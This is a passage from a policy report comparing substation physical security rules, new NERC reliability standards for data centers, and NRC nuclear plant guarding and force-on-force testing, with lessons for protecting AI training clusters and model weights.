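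CIP-014 didn't cover these substations. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that they and the substations attacked near Tacoma, Washington, that Christmas had little apparent physical security. Leaving out the Moore County sites was correct by the standard's own test, because the rest of the eastern grid kept running. But the comparison with Metcalf is uncomfortable, because an attack that cut off no customer's power led to a federal standard that didn't cover substations whose failure left most of a county without power in December.

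FERC responded within two weeks with an order, described in its *Item E-27* (2022), giving NERC 120 days to report on whether CIP-014 covered the right sites, whether the risk assessments were good enough, and whether every high-voltage substation and primary control center should have some minimum protection.

NERC responded in April 2023 and recommended against widening coverage. Robb said its analysis had found no additional stations whose loss could cause instability, separation or cascading failures. One large multistate utility had assessed all of its substations and reached the same conclusion. This is reasonable evidence that the standard covers the stations that could bring down the wider grid, but it is irrelevant to whether a county deserves protection from a four-day blackout.

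NERC also opposed a common minimum. Robb argued that hardening is expensive and that the right amount depends on local conditions, including how quickly a utility can isolate a damaged substation and bring in spare equipment. Utilities could still choose to do more if the regulators who approve their rates agreed.

Auditors had found that owners used inconsistent methods in their risk assessments, and that some hadn't supplied the expected studies or justified their choices. NERC blamed vague wording in the standard. These flaws weaken NERC's case for keeping coverage unchanged, because a poor study can leave a station off the list of those that must be protected.

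Panelists at an August 2023 FERC and NERC conference on the subject opposed mandatory minimums, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*. The next month, the Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), an advocacy group, told FERC that an upgrade was "long overdue." It wanted coverage to depend on the models that regional grid operators use to plan and run the system, which could take some of the judgment away from the companies that pay for the protection.

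North Carolina responded with a law that increased the penalties for damaging energy facilities, effective December 2023. The deterrent is probably weak because the people who attacked Metcalf and Moore County have never been caught.

### The 2026 revision

FERC approved the revised standard, CIP-014-4, on September 10, 2026, and companies have until October 1, 2028, to comply, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026). The revision mostly changes how owners decide which stations are critical. It doesn't widen coverage, and it leaves the duties on threat assessments, security plans and outside reviews substantively unchanged, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

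Owners will need a written method for their risk assessments, including the criteria for calling a station critical. They will also have to simulate the loss of a station in two ways. A steady-state study calculates where power flows once the grid has settled. A dynamic study covers the first seconds after the loss, when generators can fall out of step and turn a manageable failure into a collapse. An owner who ran only the steady-state study could miss a critical station.

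The revision also makes owners consider neighboring stations, under what Ampyx Cyber describes as a 1,500-foot proximity rule. This makes sense because one group of attackers could easily hit two stations that close together. Companies that share a station must agree on who does what. Every covered owner will have to repeat the assessment at least every 36 months. Previously, an owner that had found no critical stations could wait 60 months.

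None of this would have put a fence or a guard at the Moore County substations unless a better study had shown that losing them could destabilize the eastern grid.

Industry voters were slow to approve even these modest changes. The first draft received 11.67 percent approval in July 2024, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). Later drafts reached 47 percent, 57 percent and 79 percent, and the final ballot in June 2026 reached 80 percent. Some companies objected to the more frequent assessments and to paying outside verifiers more often.

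The compliance deadline will fall almost six years after FERC's review order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Directs NERC to Present Security Report in Response to Physical Attacks* (2023) warned at the start that changing standards takes a long time. FERC's departing chairman wanted Congress to give the agency emergency powers over physical threats. In 2014, FERC got a new standard much faster by setting a 90-day deadline.

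### A few sites or many

The argument for concentrating on a few vital sites is largely financial. Installing cameras at 10,000 substations would cost $2 billion at $200,000 per substation, and cameras would not stop gunfire. Robb counted almost 1,700 physical security incidents reported across the industry in 2022, most of which had no effect on the grid. Spending millions of dollars on every substation to prevent the few incidents that do affect the grid would be a poor use of customers' money.

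Attackers can still choose unprotected sites. In November 2022, attacks on six substations in Oregon and Washington State disrupted power at five of them. CIP-014-4 will require owners to consider two adjacent stations, but a coordinated attack could hit several that are miles apart.

Attackers also target sites that the rule covers. In February 2023, law enforcement stopped a plot by domestic extremists to attack five substations around Baltimore. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* concluded that the targets appeared to be subject to CIP-014. Because no attack took place, the case doesn't show whether the required security plans would have worked.

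For smaller substations, faster recovery is probably a better investment than walls. Transformers Magazine's *Mystery lingers after Moore County substation attack* reports that Duke has tried to improve its grid so that one failure doesn't black out thousands of customers. Robb recommended standardizing equipment, which makes spares easier to share, and rearranging transmission systems so that fewer stations are critical. These measures also help after an ice storm. But federal reliability standards can't require a utility to build new lines, and in 2014 FERC dropped a proposal to make NERC report on resilience.

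As with substations, a regulator could identify the few very large AI training clusters and concentrate protection against sabotage there. The regulator would still need to decide what harm makes a cluster critical. CIP-014 covers substations whose loss would endanger everyone else on the network, but losing a training cluster would first hurt its owner, who already has a good reason to protect it.

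This approach doesn't suit model weights, because a small data center may hold the same weights as the largest cluster. Faster recovery also can't help once someone has stolen the weights.

### Writing a rule after one event

The Metcalf attack led to a physical security standard for the grid, CIP-014. FERC acknowledged in 2014 that existing standards didn't specifically require companies to protect the grid against physical attack. In *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*, a review for Congress, Parfomak (2018) judged that the grid was probably more physically secure than five years earlier, at least by CIP-014's own objectives, though many measures were still unfinished.

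The standard also covers little beyond the kind of facility attacked at Metcalf. It applies to transmission substations and their control centers but not to power plants. One group asked for a second standard to fill such gaps, and FERC refused because it saw too little evidence that one was needed. A regulator that requires such evidence may not act until after another attack.

Writing the rule quickly probably also caused some of its flaws. NERC's draft applied to stations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability but never defined the word, and FERC ordered NERC to remove or clarify it. The vague instructions for risk assessments lasted much longer. Auditors found that they had led to inconsistent results, and the corrected version won't be binding until 2028.

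AI developers could become subject to a rule in the same way. If Congress had legislated in the weeks after the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026, it might well have required stronger buildings and backup sites. These measures would have done little to stop someone from stealing model weights, and the backup sites could have made theft easier.

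## Data centers come under grid reliability rules

Large data centers may soon have to follow mandatory federal rules because they can disrupt the electric grid. In November 2026, NERC sent FERC the first reliability standards written for them. Accidental power disturbances prompted the standards, which cover electrical behavior rather than theft or sabotage. They would still give a federal regulator some direct authority over the buildings where companies train frontier models.

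### Why a data center can disturb the grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, generators speed up, and frequency and voltage rise. If either rises too far, power plants and other equipment disconnect to protect themselves, and the disturbance can spread.

Most big industrial customers can't change their power demand in an instant. IFP gives the example of an aluminum smelter, whose heavy electrical equipment takes seconds or minutes to adjust. In a data center, software controls tens of thousands of chips, which can drop or resume a gigawatt of demand in a fraction of a second. Even in an early, fairly small training cluster, demand could swing by tens of megawatts when the chips paused together for a checkpoint. Some operators run dummy calculations to keep demand steady, which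 can waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year at a gigawatt site.

The largest disturbances so far began outside the data centers. A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a fraction of a second. Switching to backup power during the dip is sensible for one data center, but when dozens switch at once, the grid suddenly has far too much power.

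In July 2024, a fault on a Virginia transmission line caused the grid to lose about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. According to Wilson and colleagues, the loss was spread across 60 points and 25 substations, and voltages became abnormal. Texas has had more than 25 incidents in which large computing sites dropped between 100 and 450 megawatts.

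A much larger loss followed in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported a loss of 3.8 gigawatts, more than twice the 2024 loss. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, reported nearly 3.9 gigawatts and called it the largest such event in its history. The utility's equipment had cleared the original fault normally. The loss affected voltage and frequency across the entire eastern grid, but PJM's control room managed the effects safely.

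PJM called the danger serious when it announced rules it wanted FERC to approve, so it had a reason to stress the risk. But the loss was large enough to take seriously, at more than a third of the roughly 10 gigawatts that PJM supplies to all computing sites of 50 megawatts or more.

These events are a stronger reason for regulation than the loss of a training cluster, which mainly hurts its owner. A company that disconnects during a voltage dip protects its own servers, but everyone else on the grid has to deal with the consequences.

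### From voluntary alerts to a federal filing

NERC formed a task force on large electricity users later in 2024, according to *NERC Large Load Actions*, a timeline by its chief engineer (Lauby, 2026). In September 2025, NERC issued a "Level 2" alert, which recommended precautions and asked power companies how they were handling these customers. Their answers showed that most lacked adequate procedures. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a more urgent "Level 3" alert and published a voluntary guideline.

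The alerts had limited force. They went to companies already registered with NERC, and data centers had no registration category of their own. IFP points out that even a Level 3 alert only requires companies to report what they have done.

On July 16, six days before the second Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for "computational loads," meaning electricity demand from servers and other information technology equipment, by December 31. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), also requires NERC to submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC had already promised to file by the end of 2026, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timeline could provide. FERC left the technical content to NERC.

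NERC opened its drafts for comment in August. They passed the final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). That was about five months after drafting began. By comparison, the revised physical security standard for substations took almost two years from its first ballot to its last. NERC saved time by reusing language from existing standards and postponing the most contentious technical requirements.

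*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. The NERC standards were therefore awaiting FERC's approval in early December 2026 and not yet binding. Brinckman (2026), an employee of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, estimated in the briefing *NERC Computational Load Standards* that approval would come in early 2027. IFP expected no enforceable duties before 2028. Each standard has its own implementation plan, so some duties may start earlier than others.

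### Data centers as "users" of the grid

NERC doesn't need a new law to regulate data centers. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the basis for all its mandatory standards, covers the "users, owners, and operators" of the bulk power system. In the past, NERC imposed duties almost entirely on companies that owned or ran power plants and transmission equipment. IFP explains that data centers are covered as users. FERC's order directs NERC to create registration rules for data centers but doesn't discuss whether "users" includes them.

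Registration would make a data center company directly responsible to NERC and FERC, regardless of its utility's duties, and expose it to the same daily fines as a utility.

The statute also limits what FERC can demand. FERC ordered the new standards under a provision that lets it address a specific matter to carry out section 215, whose purpose is grid reliability. Since the Act counts cybersecurity protection as part of reliability, FERC could probably require a data center to secure any system that could disturb the grid. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule against copying model weights, because someone could steal them without changing the site's electricity demand. Congress would probably have to grant that authority separately.

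### Who would have to register

NERC's first proposal, in April 2026, covered sites that had at least 20 megawatts of total demand, including at least 1 megawatt from computing, and were connected at 60 kilovolts or more. A factory with a modest server room could have met that test. In August, after receiving comments, NERC raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts and limited the rule to sites that "primarily" contain information technology equipment. The version in the October ballot kept the higher thresholds (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

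According to Brinckman, data centers in the United States are expected to draw about 79,500 megawatts by the end of 2027, and NERC's new thresholds would capture about 86 percent of that. Raising the size threshold to 75 megawatts, the figure Texas uses, would lower that share to about 80 percent. The sites below NERC's thresholds would draw some 11,000 megawatts, nearly three times the July 2026 loss. They are probably too scattered to disconnect all at once, but a cluster of them in one county could add to the next disturbance.

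Large training clusters will easily exceed 50 megawatts. The definition also covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud data centers, so the register will include many facilities that hold no valuable models. This breadth is reasonable for a rule about electricity, since a bitcoin mine can drop off the grid as abruptly as a training cluster, but it makes the register a poor guide to which facilities need protection against spies.

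The two categories of registrant are the computational load owner, which owns and maintains the site, and the computational load operator, which runs it. An AI developer that rents space may be neither, so a security regulator that borrowed NERC's categories would have to add a third for such developers.

### What the three standards require

The most detailed public account of the August drafts is *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a briefing from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Suppose a company wants to connect a 300-megawatt training center to a high-voltage line.

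CLO-001 covers a site's connection to the grid. Grid planners must study how the site would affect power flows, short circuits and the stability of the grid in the seconds after a disturbance. The owner must cooperate and supply data on when the site disconnects, how it recovers, how much of its demand comes from computing, and what the computers will be used for. The last item helps planners because a site that trains models can behave very differently from one that answers customers' questions. The owner must update the data at least every 13 months and show that its computer model of the site matches the installed equipment.

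Once the site is running, CLO-002 requires the company to give grid operators the data they specify for monitoring the grid and to follow their operating instructions. Both sides must have a working way to communicate and a way to detect when it fails, and the data center's staff must be trained to take spoken instructions.

CLO-003 should help investigators reconstruct a disturbance. The company must record when its circuit breakers open and close. Whoever owns the main transformer must record the electrical conditions there, with synchronized clocks so that investigators can match events at different sites. Owners also need a process for choosing and coordinating the settings of the protective equipment that disconnects the site.

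With these standards in place, grid operators would have been better prepared for the July 2026 event and could have investigated it more easily. But the standards would not have required the data centers to stay connected and keep drawing power through a brief dip in voltage or frequency, which is called "ride-through." NERC left that requirement for a second phase, and in August a working group was preparing a formal request for a ride-through standard.

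Regional authorities are moving faster. The Texas utility commission voted unanimously in July to adopt its own rules (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). PJM asked FERC on November 16 for ride-through rules that would take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get at least a year. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them.

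### The missing security duties

Meier's account of the three standards includes no cybersecurity or physical security duty. Brinckman lists the 12 existing standards that NERC drew on for their wording, and none is a CIP standard. FERC's July order doesn't call for security measures either. Registration alone wouldn't impose security duties, because each NERC standard applies only to the kinds of companies it names, and the CIP standards were written for power companies.

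In its voluntary guideline in May, NERC recommended encrypted communications, controls on remote access, penetration testing and other protections for large computing sites. IFP found that only one commenter, ERCOT, directly raised critical infrastructure protection during the early drafting, and ERCOT recommended leaving it for the second phase. By August, a request for a security standard and an accompanying white paper were on their way to NERC's Security Working Group. Security standards for data centers may follow, but NERC hadn't committed to a date.

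Leaving security out probably helped NERC meet its deadline. It also means an auditor could confirm that a data center reports its power use correctly but would have no authority to ask whether an outsider could log in and change it.

### What data center companies object to

*NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, a note on the April proposal by the law firm Steptoe, urged data center developers to take part in the process because of the work of complying and the "substantial" risk of FERC enforcement. Some of NERC's later changes reduced that burden. It raised the thresholds, and it proposed removing computing sites from two older standards so that a company couldn't face two violations for the same failure.

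The objection is weaker against the first three standards, which mostly require information, communication and recording equipment. Ride-through rules could cost much more. Wilson and colleagues expect companies to have to reconsider their protective settings, backup power and equipment specifications. Staying connected through a dip also puts a site's servers at some risk. NERC's working group has suggested different requirements and start dates for sites that already operate or have signed connection agreements, which would lower retrofit costs.

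The companies may worry more about delay than about paperwork. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to declare that PJM could make large new data centers wait until the grid had enough capacity to serve them reliably. In a joint filing, the Data Center Coalition and a group called P3 answered that the complaint would add uncertainty and make it harder to connect large sites. They were objecting to being made to wait, not to reliability standards, but their response suggests that regulators could offer faster connection in return for better security.

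### Faster connection in return for security

IFP proposed such a trade before FERC acted. In February 2026, Dominion, the utility at the center of both Virginia events, had requests from large customers for about 70 gigawatts, nearly triple its record demand. The Energy Department had already suggested connecting customers to the grid faster if they agree to use less power when supply is short. IFP wanted FERC to offer this faster path only to data centers that first secured their "grid-facing" systems, such as backup power, protective relays and the software that manages the site's power demand.

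The company would have to list these systems and separate them from its office network and its AI computing. It would also need multi-factor authentication, tight limits on vendors' remote access, and physical protection for its own substation. The company would have to promptly tell the grid operator about any intrusion that could affect the site's power use. An outside assessor would check the measures before the site received power and periodically afterward. Meanwhile, FERC would order NERC to write permanent security standards for all registered computing sites.

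IFP is most concerned about an intruder who takes over the load-management software and repeatedly starts and stops gigawatt-scale jobs. Part of its evidence that AI makes this more likely is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model must disrupt a simulated power plant's cooling tower. In March 2026, the best average result was 1.4 of seven steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP accepts that this doesn't prove the model could break into a well-defended plant or data center. In the July event, the eastern grid absorbed a sudden loss of 3.8 gigawatts, which is somewhat reassuring. But an attacker could repeat the swing and choose a day when the grid was already under strain.

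The proposal wouldn't have to wait for NERC to finish a standard, and companies that paid for security would get something valuable in return. But FERC's July order didn't adopt the proposal's security terms, and work on faster connections is going ahead. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported in November that PJM had proposed a single one-year review of connection requests, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers supplying their own generating capacity, and clearer costs. If companies get faster connections without security conditions, regulators will have much less to bargain with.

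Any protection the rules gave model weights would be mostly incidental. Separating the grid-facing systems from the AI servers would make it harder for a hacker who entered through a cooling contractor to reach those servers. It would not stop a thief who copied the weights using a researcher's stolen login, because the thief would not need to go through the grid-facing systems.

The software that schedules training jobs also determines when thousands of chips start and stop, so someone who controlled it could sharply change the site's power demand without hacking the building's electrical controls. FERC could reasonably count this software as grid-facing. Security rules would then reach closer to the model weights, but they would still cover only systems that can affect the power supply.

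The trade would also cover only companies that wanted the faster path, so a data center that accepted the ordinary wait would have no security duties until NERC wrote permanent standards. An off-grid site that generates all its own power would avoid both the trade's conditions and the permanent standards, because NERC's definition applies only to sites supplied through the bulk power system. Excluding such a site makes sense for reliability, since it can't disturb anyone else's electricity, but it may hold the same model weights as a site on the grid. Going off-grid is expensive because it requires spare generators and a private power network. Security conditions alone probably wouldn't drive many developers to do it, but long waits for a grid connection already give them a reason.

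## Armed protection of nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that every nuclear plant must be able to defeat, whereas CIP-014 lets each substation owner decide what kind of attack to prepare for. The NRC also tests each plant's guards with a mock assault every three years.

A company can't run a reactor without a license from the NRC, and it can't get one until the NRC has approved its security plan, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The NRC can also issue binding orders without an industry vote. Its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) lists several that it issued after the September 11 attacks in 2001. In April 2003, the agency ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker, and it finished approving their new security plans 18 months later. By comparison, FERC and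 NERC took almost four years to revise the standard for critical substations.

### The attacker every plant must be able to defeat

The NRC calls its description of the attacker the design basis threat. The public version is in the *Purpose and scope* section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It starts with a team of well-trained people who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to destroy. They may split into groups and come through several entrances at once. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and an employee may help them by disabling alarms or joining the attack. A plant must also be ready for an insider, a truck bomb, a boat bomb and a cyberattack.

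The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. Plants receive those details in confidence. The secrecy is sensible, since a terrorist group could bring more people if it knew the number, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the standard is demanding.

The NRC wrote the first version of its design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defend against, in the late 1970s. It added a truck bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant site the same year. The 2003 revision added more attackers and weapons and a larger bomb. In 2007, the agency added cyberattacks and boat bombs to the regulation. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* noted that the new rule didn't cover attacks from the air. Drones hit Amazon's data centers in March, and the physicist Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of the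 NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the agency has never required defenses against drones or jets (Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*).

The design basis threat is meant to be the attack that the NRC thinks a private company should be able to handle by itself, not the worst attack imaginable.

A separate version covers the theft of plutonium and highly enriched uranium and applies to two fuel facilities, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee. Power plants only have to prevent sabotage. The theft version is a closer match for model weights, but stolen uranium has to be carried past the guards, while weights can be copied and sent out over a network.

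### From the fence to the control room

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes three zones at each plant. An outer buffer surrounds a "protected area," which contains the "vital areas" that hold the most important equipment. The main rule, eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, sets out the defenses an intruder would face.

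A clear strip of ground with sensors and cameras runs along the fence of the protected area. The sensors have to detect an intruder before he gets through the fence. The alarm sounds in two staffed stations, which the company must design so that a single act can't disable both. Operators check video from just before and after the alarm to see whether a person or an animal caused it. They then alert the armed responders, at least ten of whom must be inside the protected area at all times. An intruder has to get through at least two barriers to reach vital equipment. The control room must be bullet-resistant, and vehicle barriers keep truck bombs at a distance.

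Guards must reach their positions before attackers get through the barriers. Suppose the attackers need four minutes and the guards need three. The guards will arrive in time if sensors detect the attack immediately, but too late if detection takes two minutes. Bandwidth limits can similarly delay the theft of model weights by slowing the copying, but the delay helps only if someone is watching for the theft and can stop it in time.

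Barriers don't stop people who are allowed inside, so before giving workers unescorted access, a plant verifies their identity, checks their criminal and credit histories, and has a psychologist assess them. Colleagues learn to watch for worrying behavior. A separate "fitness for duty" program covers drug and alcohol tests and limits on working hours.

Nuclear plants have to keep people in vital areas within sight of each other only when there is credible information about a threat. Otherwise, an authorized worker can be alone with vital equipment. The rule for alarm stations is stricter, because an operator can't switch off a sensor or unlock a protected door unless the operator in the other station agrees. An AI developer would want to require a second person's approval for every export of model weights, not only after a specific warning, because a thief can copy weights without leaving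 visible damage.

The cyber rule, adopted in 2009, covers computers that support safety, security and emergency functions. It requires plants to protect them against the cyberattack in the design basis threat, but lets plants choose among approved ways of doing so. A common one is the data diode, a device that lets readings leave the reactor's network but blocks all incoming data. A data diode installed the same way would help protect a training cluster from sabotage, but it wouldn't stop a thief from sending model weights out.

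Inspectors now find more security problems in cybersecurity than in any other area. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 of them from 26 cybersecurity inspections. Almost all of the 61 were of very low significance, and the agency expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants' programs mature. The cybersecurity rule was 16 years old by then, although the current inspection program began only in 2022.

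### Attacking the plant to see if the guards can stop it

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" a target set. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Congress made the tests mandatory in 2005.

NRC inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and play out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they found. The attack team then carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives, normally in two exercises per inspection.

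The mock attackers have not always been independent of the industry. In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, hired Wackenhut, a security contractor that also guarded about half the plants, to run the attack team. Plants also know about the exercises in advance, because they have to put a second guard force on duty while the regular one protects the real site. At one exercise that GAO observed, someone had failed to protect information about the planned attack, which may have helped the guards perform better.

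The NRC held 33 exercises in 2025 and canceled three because of bad weather and the government shutdown.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defense successfully | 30 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant didn't show that its defense works | 2 |

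There were eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, with zero to two each year. The record was much worse before 2001. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants by 1998, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though they had strengthened their security for the tests. Even Lyman, a critic, agrees that performance has improved significantly since then. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from testing, since plants also added guards and barriers after 2001.

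When a plant fails an exercise, inspectors promptly review the weakness, and the company adds temporary protection if needed while it works on a permanent fix. The NRC grades inspection findings from Green, for very low significance, through White and Yellow to Red. All eight ineffective exercises since 2018 led to Green findings. NRC policy is to take no further action on a Green finding once the company has corrected the problem. That encourages quick repairs, but it's odd to give the least serious grade when a plant's guards have failed to stop an attack they are supposed to be able to defeat.

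Even so, an inspector who watches a mock attack sees whether the guards can stop the attackers, which the grid's paperwork audits can't reveal.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

A plant that passes a scheduled exercise can still be badly guarded on an ordinary night. In 2007, a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep in the "ready room," where armed responders wait between patrols. Exelon owned and ran the plant, and the guards worked for Wackenhut.

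In March 2007, a former Wackenhut manager had already warned the NRC in a letter that guards at the plant were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to Exelon, which reported that it couldn't substantiate it. The agency's own inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, hadn't caught the problem. The New York television station WCBS exposed it in September by telling the NRC about the video and then broadcasting it.

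A special inspection confirmed that several guards had been inattentive more than once, though the NRC concluded that this had not significantly degraded the plant's overall security. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut and took over guarding the plant. In January 2009, the NRC proposed a fine of $65,000.

The fine was tiny compared with the $10 million penalty that grid regulators imposed ten years later for Duke's cybersecurity violations. But the NRC can also impose a stronger penalty by ordering a plant to shut down. A one-gigawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, so a day offline would cost far more than the Peach Bottom fine. A regulator will rarely want to use such a severe penalty, however, so for most lapses a company faces a small fine or none.

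The NRC mistakenly let the company investigate itself. The guard who made the video had seen what the inspectors missed, but the agency didn't act until a television station got involved. Any regime for AI developers would also need a way to hear from employees directly and check what they report.

### What armed guards cost

The smallest possible payroll can be roughly estimated from the rule's minimum of ten responders. Staffing ten posts around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 full-time guards, before allowing for vacations and training. If each guard costs the company $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, the total is $4.2 million a year. Real guard forces are larger, since plants also need people at the gates, in the alarm stations and on patrol. Each plant's security plan records its actual minimum, but the plans are confidential.

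The Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that plants had spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and early 2006. That averages about $18 million for each of the 65 sites operating at the time. The total comes from the industry, which was then arguing that some of the NRC's demands were too expensive.

These sums would be a small part of the budget for a frontier data center, which can cost tens of billions of dollars.

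### Enemies of the United States

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts nuclear plant licensees from having to protect their plants against attacks by an "enemy of the United States," whether a foreign government or another person. The regulation dates from 1967. NRC officials told GAO that the concern at the time was a Cuban attack on a nuclear plant in Florida.

The phrase could easily cover al Qaeda, but the NRC didn't use it that way when it revised the design basis threat in 2003. It argued instead that a private security force can't reasonably be expected to defend against some threats, such as an attack from the air. According to GAO, the NRC clarified in 2007 that the exclusion was meant for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

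This line is reasonable for bombers and missiles, since no power company should have to buy air defenses. It is harder to draw for hacking, because a foreign intelligence agency may exploit the same unpatched software as a criminal gang. The army can't guard a company's network for it, so the company has to provide most of the defense whoever the attacker is.

The NRC still focuses mainly on attackers who don't work for a government. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, June 2026), a proposal to rewrite the agency's security rules, cites the design basis threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors" as a reason to let staff view sensitive security information on networked computers instead of only on isolated ones.

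A similar exclusion for state-backed attackers would remove the most important protections from a rule on securing model weights. RAND's two highest security levels are meant to stop attackers with the resources of a state. If AI developers didn't have to defend against these attackers, the government would have to, and it would need access to the developers' networks to do it.

### Who decides how strong the attacker is

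The design basis threat determines how much a plant must spend on security, so the industry has good reason to argue about it. GAO examined how the NRC wrote the 2003 version and found the process "generally logical and well defined." NRC specialists studied terrorist attacks around the world and recommended which attacker capabilities to include.

The specialists then showed a draft to the industry and other interested parties. The industry objected to including certain weapons, arguing that they were too expensive to defend against or that only an enemy of the United States would have them. The specialists dropped some of these weapons from their recommendations. The NRC's commissioners later left out two more that the specialists thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant.

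NRC officials said the specialists had changed their minds after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable, not because the industry had complained. GAO didn't claim otherwise, but it criticized the process for making it appear that the threat depended on what the industry considered feasible. It accepted that commissioners could consider what a private guard force can reasonably do, but wanted them to set explicit criteria for deciding.

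NRC (2006) replied in a letter that it "rejects any implication of arbitrariness." It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment and that their voting records already explained their decisions. It said it had consulted the industry while drafting the threat description because plants needed better protection quickly after September 11, and had since returned to its usual practice of finishing a proposal before asking for comments.

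The last point is the most persuasive, because the agency admits that the sequence was unusual and says it has changed it. The defense of unwritten criteria is weaker, because outsiders can't see the classified evidence and need some other way to tell whether a judgment was about terrorists or budgets. GAO later marked its recommendation for explicit criteria as implemented, citing the 2007 threat rule. But the changes it mentioned were new kinds of attack and a clearer exclusion for foreign militaries. It didn't mention a test of what private guards can reasonably handle.

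The same pressure would be greater in AI, where a few companies would know more than the regulator about their systems and the cost of defending them. It would help if intelligence analysts described what attackers can do before anyone discusses cost. Officials could then decide and publicly state how much of that threat the companies must defend against.

### The rewrite after the 2025 executive order

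On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC in Executive Order 14300 to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." The agency has been changing its inspections and the rules.

In 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to combine 11 security inspection procedures into four. The NRC says the new program will still cover every key part of a plant's security with fewer resources. Lyman says the agency has cut resources for some routine physical and cyber inspections by more than half.

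The larger change is to force-on-force testing. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running its own exercises and instead observe one that each plant conducts, so that plants get better at finding their own weaknesses. Lyman calls the plan legally dubious, given the 2005 law, and says the agency's staff hadn't offered the commissioners this option.

The industry made a similar proposal before 2001. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who then led the NRC's tests, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford." That is harsh, since an observer can still notice slow or confused guards, but a company that designs its own test can avoid the attack it is least prepared for. The current exercises are convincing largely because inspectors choose the scenarios after looking for weaknesses.

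The agency published its proposed security rule in June 2026. For power plants, the main changes are:

| Subject | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten inside the protected area | Each plant sets its own number; it may rely on police, but needs the commissioners' approval to rely on outside forces alone |
| What the guards must prevent | Serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel | A release of radiation above a set dose |
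| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Guards' participation in full exercises | Every year | Every three years, though each plant still holds one exercise a year |
| Credit checks on staff | Before access and again later | Before access only |

The NRC would also change its standard of protection from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance." It says this changes only the wording, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same thing. It would also cut about 19 percent of the cybersecurity controls in one of its main guidance documents.

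The best argument for the proposal is that some of the old requirements are out of date. The existing rule specifies a minimum level of outdoor lighting, for example, although modern sensors work in the dark. Ten armed guards could also be excessive at some new reactors, which may be designed so that even a successful attack would release little radiation. The proposal would make designers consider security from the start, which is usually cheaper than adding it to a finished plant.

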